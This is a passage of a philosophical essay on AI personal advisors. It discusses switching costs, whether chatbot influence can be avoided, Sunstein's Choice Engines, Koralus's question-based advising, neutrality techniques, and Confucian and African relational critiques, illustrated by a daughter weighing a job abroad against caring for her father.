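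Suppose Hannah has confided in one AI advisor for four years, telling it about her miscarriage, her brother's debts and the two jobs she left. She now suspects that it is slanted and wants to switch. European data protection law gives her a right to take the data she provided, in a form that another company's software can read. Under regulators' guidelines, the right doesn't cover the company's inferences about her, such as that she gives up on jobs too early. Losing those inferences might help her, because if a new advisor interprets the same conversations differently, she learns that the first interpretation wasn't the only one.

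A slanted advisor can still do a lot of harm before a user leaves. Suppose switching would be as much trouble to Hannah as losing $200, and she notices only a quarter of the harm the slant does her. She leaves once the harm she notices exceeds $200, so the company can do her up to $800 of harm. If moving her history becomes easy and the trouble falls to $20, the limit falls to $80. But if she notices only a hundredth of the harm, the limit is $2,000 even when switching is that easy. Rules that help people switch therefore do little on their own against influence that people can't see.

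Hannah is much freer than Anderson's workers in one respect. She can ask a second chatbot the same question without giving up the first, whereas an employee can't try out another boss so easily. But if both chatbots share a slant, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

The appeal to consent fails completely for people who never used the advisor. Hannah's brother didn't agree to let a chatbot characterise him, and he can't leave a service he never joined. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, commenting on Lazar's lecture, points out that feminist philosophers made a similar case about the family. They argued that matters others called private were political, because these matters shaped people's options and gave some people power over others.

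The objection about states is right on two points. A company doesn't need an electorate's permission to offer advice, and a small, openly Catholic or utilitarian advisor should be free to advise according to its beliefs. But political standards can still apply to companies. Bans on cruelty and manipulation can cover advisors of every size, just as the law against defrauding customers covers corner shops. Heavier duties, such as opening the system to outside inspection, should depend on how many people use an advisor and how hard it is for them to notice a slant and stop using it.

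### Every advisor shapes its users

A company that accepted all this could still object that the standard is impossible to meet. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies always help to shape how people see the world and act in it. His main example in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) is prenatal ultrasound. A scan can present the fetus as a possible patient and make the expectant parents responsible for a decision about its life. Refusing the scan is also a decision, which parents didn't face before the technology existed. Verbeek thinks freedom lies in how people relate to the things that shape them, since it can't mean the absence of such influence.

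An AI advisor may influence people just by being available. After a quarrel, a husband might once have gone to bed angry and felt better in the morning. Now he can type "Should I leave her?" at midnight and get an answer, so a bad mood becomes a question that needs settling. Rewording the reply would not remove this effect.

Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about politics. They argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is also a position. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also impossible to verify fully, since outsiders can't see a developer's intentions and nobody can predict all the consequences of a reply. The same problems arise in personal advice. For example, telling an unhappy wife to take her time is not neutral if it means she spends another year in the marriage.

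Sunstein has long defended nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, partly by arguing that they are inevitable. An employer, for example, has to enrol its staff in a pension unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make everyone choose, and each arrangement has some effect on what people choose. He counts even a sunny day or a romantic moon as part of the "architecture" of a choice.

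Koralus replies that this use of "architecture" is too broad to be useful. Many old cities grew without a planner, and it would be odd to say that the unexplored Amazon has garden architecture. He also thinks people overestimate how easily wording changes decisions. Experienced traders are less prone to some framing effects, and he cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

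This reply is more convincing for the moon than for chatbots, because nobody designed the moon to affect romance, while developers select a chatbot's training data, write its rules and grade its answers. Verbeek and Sunstein are right that developers can't avoid influencing users, even if they never meant to produce a particular effect. But that makes it more important to know whose influence it is and whether anyone can correct it.

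### Choice engines and who decides what counts as a mistake

Sunstein thinks AI influence can serve liberal ends. *Liberal AI* (2026) suggests that the law might authorise or even require his "Choice Engines", which correct people's biases but keep every option open. They would target what he calls internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves, such as a year of regret after resigning in anger. Sunstein accepts that self-interested companies could use them to exploit people, and he wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

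The Cosmos Institute objects that keeping options open protects only part of freedom. It distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, deciding what to want. A Choice Engine could increase agency while eroding autonomy. To correct someone's bias, the engine needs a standard for what that person would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, and somebody has to supply that standard. Suppose a woman turns down a promotion because she wants her evenings free. The engine could treat this as a bias towards present comfort or as what she values most.

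The Institute also describes what it calls constitutional drift. Each time the woman accepts a recommendation, the engine uses her choice as evidence of what she wants and builds its next recommendation on it. After several rounds, the engine's recommendations match what she wants, but they have also shaped what she wants. She would feel that she was becoming more rational, but no one could tell from her own reports whether she was right.

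The Institute cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school students as evidence that relying on AI weakens judgment. Students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse on a later exam without it. The experiment tested schoolwork, which students do to learn. Many people don't want to become good at choosing car insurance, and they would lose little if an engine chose it for them. The Institute's argument, which it takes from Mill, is stronger for decisions such as whether to forgive a friend, because people learn what they value partly by making them.

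Koralus identifies a conflict in Sunstein's position. Sunstein wants designers of nudges to be open about them, but he also wants AI to tailor them to each person. If everyone in a town sees the same warning label on a sugary drink, they can discuss it and complain. If each person gets a different nudge, they may share only a general notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest". Koralus compares this to the cookie banners on European websites, which people click away. People could not solve this problem by talking to their neighbours, though a regulator could partly solve it by comparing the advice given to thousands of users.

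### Advice that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to work more like a philosophy tutor. A good tutor doesn't try to convert students to a theory. The tutor makes sure that they have faced the main questions and can defend whatever answer they give, so a student may reach the opposite conclusion from the tutor and still have done well. (The Cosmos Institute funded Koralus's work, so the two criticisms of Sunstein are not fully independent.)

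His account rests on a state he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. A decision is in equilibrium, relative to a set of questions, if considering any of them would leave it unchanged. Suppose Tomas is about to accept a job abroad. Questions about the salary, the climate and his career wouldn't change his decision, but "Who will visit your mother?" might. People have to respond to relevant questions when they come up, but they don't have to look for every possible question, which would make it impossible to decide anything.

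The account explains why only some nudges are objectionable. In Koralus's example, a hungry customer usually orders fish and vegetables, and would stick to that choice after thinking it over. A large sign on the delivery app showing what is most popular makes the customer worry about missing out and order something else. That worry wouldn't survive much reflection, so the sign has moved the customer away from a choice that would. A question about Tomas's mother moves him toward such a choice, because he would probably be glad someone had asked.

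Much then depends on which questions belong in the set. Koralus thinks communities work this out over time, much as scientists have agreed that they needn't refute every sceptic before they publish. Users would own their AI systems, keep their conversations private and choose whose sets of questions to draw on. This would spread the power to steer people without removing it. Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's own views influence which questions come up. A wife might also choose the questions of a religious community in which nobody asks whether a husband is violent. If she mentions being afraid to go home, her advisor should ask anyway, so the rule against cruelty can't depend on the community she chose.

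Questions are also the wrong response to some requests. The woman whose boyfriend locked her out at night needs the address of somewhere safe.

### Whether the standard needs neutrality

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. They had political questions in mind, so the table applies their techniques to a personal one. It also adds the replies and some of the drawbacks.

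| Technique | Response to "Should I leave my husband?" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss it | She gets no help and may not learn her rights |
| Avoidance | Explains how divorce works | It doesn't answer her, and a bare fact can sound like a hint |
| Reasonable pluralism | Gives the case for each option | It is long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
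| Labelling the reply | Recommends leaving and admits the slant | The slant can still influence her |
| Treating all users alike | Answers in the same way whoever asks | It may ignore relevant differences |
| Matching the user | Provides an advisor that shares her outlook | It is close to flattery |
| Labelling the whole system | States that the advisor favours reconciliation | She may not read or understand the label |
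| Diversity across systems | Leaves different advisors to lean in different ways | She benefits only if she consults several |

The researchers compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five. Treating all users alike comes closest, falling short only on user control. It is much the same as the changed-feature test for arbitrary variation.

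A standard aimed at unchecked influence doesn't require an advisor to be neutral, however. Suppose an openly Catholic advisor leans towards saving marriages, and all its users know this. It publishes its rules, can't change them without notice and lets outsiders test it. Another advisor gives perfectly balanced advice today, but its owner can tilt that advice tomorrow without telling anyone. A neutrality test would favour the second advisor, but a test for domination would favour the Catholic one despite its bias, because its users are less exposed to arbitrary power.

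A purely procedural standard would permit some bad advice. If the Catholic advisor told a battered wife to go home and pray, publishing its rules would not excuse the advice. The ban on cruelty, which Shklar never claimed was neutral, applies whatever the procedure.

The objection is still partly right. To show that an owner has tilted advice, a tester needs some idea of what untilted advice would look like, and people will disagree about that far more for divorce than for pension fees. The tester can often avoid this problem by looking for changes, such as a sudden rise in how often an advisor recommends separation, or by checking whether a payment affects the answer. A slant that has been there since the first release and that nobody paid for is much harder to identify. Setting out several views is therefore a sensible precaution on questions where people reasonably disagree, even though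 it will never be perfectly neutral.

### People who do not decide alone

The core of the reply that OpenAI approved for a woman unsure about her boyfriend was "Only you can decide." Many people would find that a strange thing to say about a marriage that joins two households. The liberal criteria seem to share the assumption that the decision belongs to the individual alone. They protect a user's judgment from outside influence, and a family could easily count as just another outside influence.

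Writers from several traditions question the liberal picture of a person. Pak-Hang Wong's *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2012) develops a Confucian ethics of technology, in which people become persons through their roles and relationships. A Confucian would therefore ask how an advisor affects a daughter's relationship with her father, as well as whether it respects her choice. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) criticises AI from the standpoint of ubuntu, a southern African ethic that also holds that people are persons through one another. The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti summed up a similar idea as "I am because we are". In an essay on African values and AI, Thaddeus Metz (2021) argues that smart machines should not simply maximise everyone's welfare, and gives "family first" as one reason. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) describes human intelligence as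 "not an isolated faculty" but one that people exercise in relationships, and holds that AI can only simulate those relationships.

These writers disagree about many things. Metz also appeals to individual dignity, and Catholic teaching treats individual conscience as important. But they could all object to an advisor that treats a mother's claim on her son as one more preference for him to weigh.

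Lang has a partial answer, because a personalized advisor can serve aims that are not individualistic, such as a man's wish to be a better son. But Lang wants to help people "by their own lights", and filial duty, as a Confucian understands it, binds even a son whose own lights tell him to move away. Queloz's third constraint, in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, similarly rests on the view that some civic burdens don't depend on personal aims. Someone who accepts that view has to explain why family burdens should be different.

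A follower of Shklar could answer that people from all these traditions fear cruelty, whatever else they disagree about. This claim has good support in extreme cases. The Confucian philosopher Mencius, for example, wrote that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and distress. But this agreement may not help in an ordinary family conflict.

### A daughter with a job offer abroad

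Suppose Mei is 31 and lives in Taipei with her widowed father. He had a stroke in the spring and needs help washing and dressing. A university in Toronto has offered her a research post she has wanted for years. Her father says a daughter does not leave a sick parent to strangers. She asks her AI advisor whether to go.

An advisor might treat this as a practical problem and point out that the new salary would easily pay for a carer. But Mei's father may be asking for her company, not for the service. Confucius says in the *Analects* that people call it filial to feed their parents, but they feed their dogs and horses too, and without respect it is hard to see the difference. Telling Mei to stay because her culture values family would be just as crude. Confucius also tells children to object gently when their parents are in the wrong, so the tradition doesn't simply support the father's wishes.

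The rule against cruelty doesn't settle Mei's question. Her father has authority over her, but he is frail and depends on her, so it isn't clear which of them is stronger. Both may suffer whatever she decides, and neither is hurting the other to get something. The rule would clearly apply if her father had hidden her passport, if her brother had threatened to beat her for leaving, or if she planned to punish her father for an unhappy childhood by leaving him without any care. People from very different traditions could agree about those cases, and they can agree on the rule partly because it doesn't apply to most of family life.

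Manipulation is harder to judge. Suppose Mei's father tells her every evening how frightened he will be when she is gone. If Mei sees her life as bound up with his, he is giving her a reason to stay. If she sees the decision as hers alone, the same words may seem like an attempt to make her feel guilty. Liberals and Confucians could therefore both reject manipulation and still disagree about whether it has happened. The disagreement matters less for the advisor's own conduct, because neither side has any reason to let a company exploit Mei's guilt to keep her subscription.

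The test for arbitrary variation isn't culturally neutral either. A tester could replace Mei with a son and check whether the advice changes. Many families expect different things of sons and daughters, or of the eldest child, so a traditional father might say that the advice *should* change. Feminists have good reason to treat that expectation as a form of power over Mei. Under the liberal criteria, an advisor shouldn't assign the care to her because she is a woman, though it can help her meet the expectation if she says she accepts it.

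A good advisor would ask Mei what she believes she owes her father and what he is most afraid of. It might ask whether her brother could share the care, or whether the university would hold the post for a year, and suggest that she discuss this with both of them before she answers. This would be more useful than telling her "only you can decide", and it wouldn't require the advisor to choose between Confucius and Mill. The advisor should also ask Mei about her values rather than guess them from her writing in Chinese.

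The critics can accept the concern with unchecked power more easily than the language of individual choice. Mhlambi also objects to the concentration of power over AI. If a few American companies train their models to treat moving out as a normal part of growing up, they could gradually change what families in Taipei expect of one another, and those families would have no say. Confucian and African critics have as much reason as liberals to demand that people outside the companies can inspect and challenge that influence.

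They may still disagree about who should be able to challenge the advice. Mei's father could argue that the decision is the family's, so he should be able to read her conversations or set the advisor to remind her of her duty. Under the liberal criteria, he could do neither unless Mei agreed. This gives the individual the final say over her family, which not everyone will accept. Mei's father can still tell her what he thinks, and the practical reason for denying him more is that if families controlled the advisor, a woman who was afraid of hers could not safely ask it for help.
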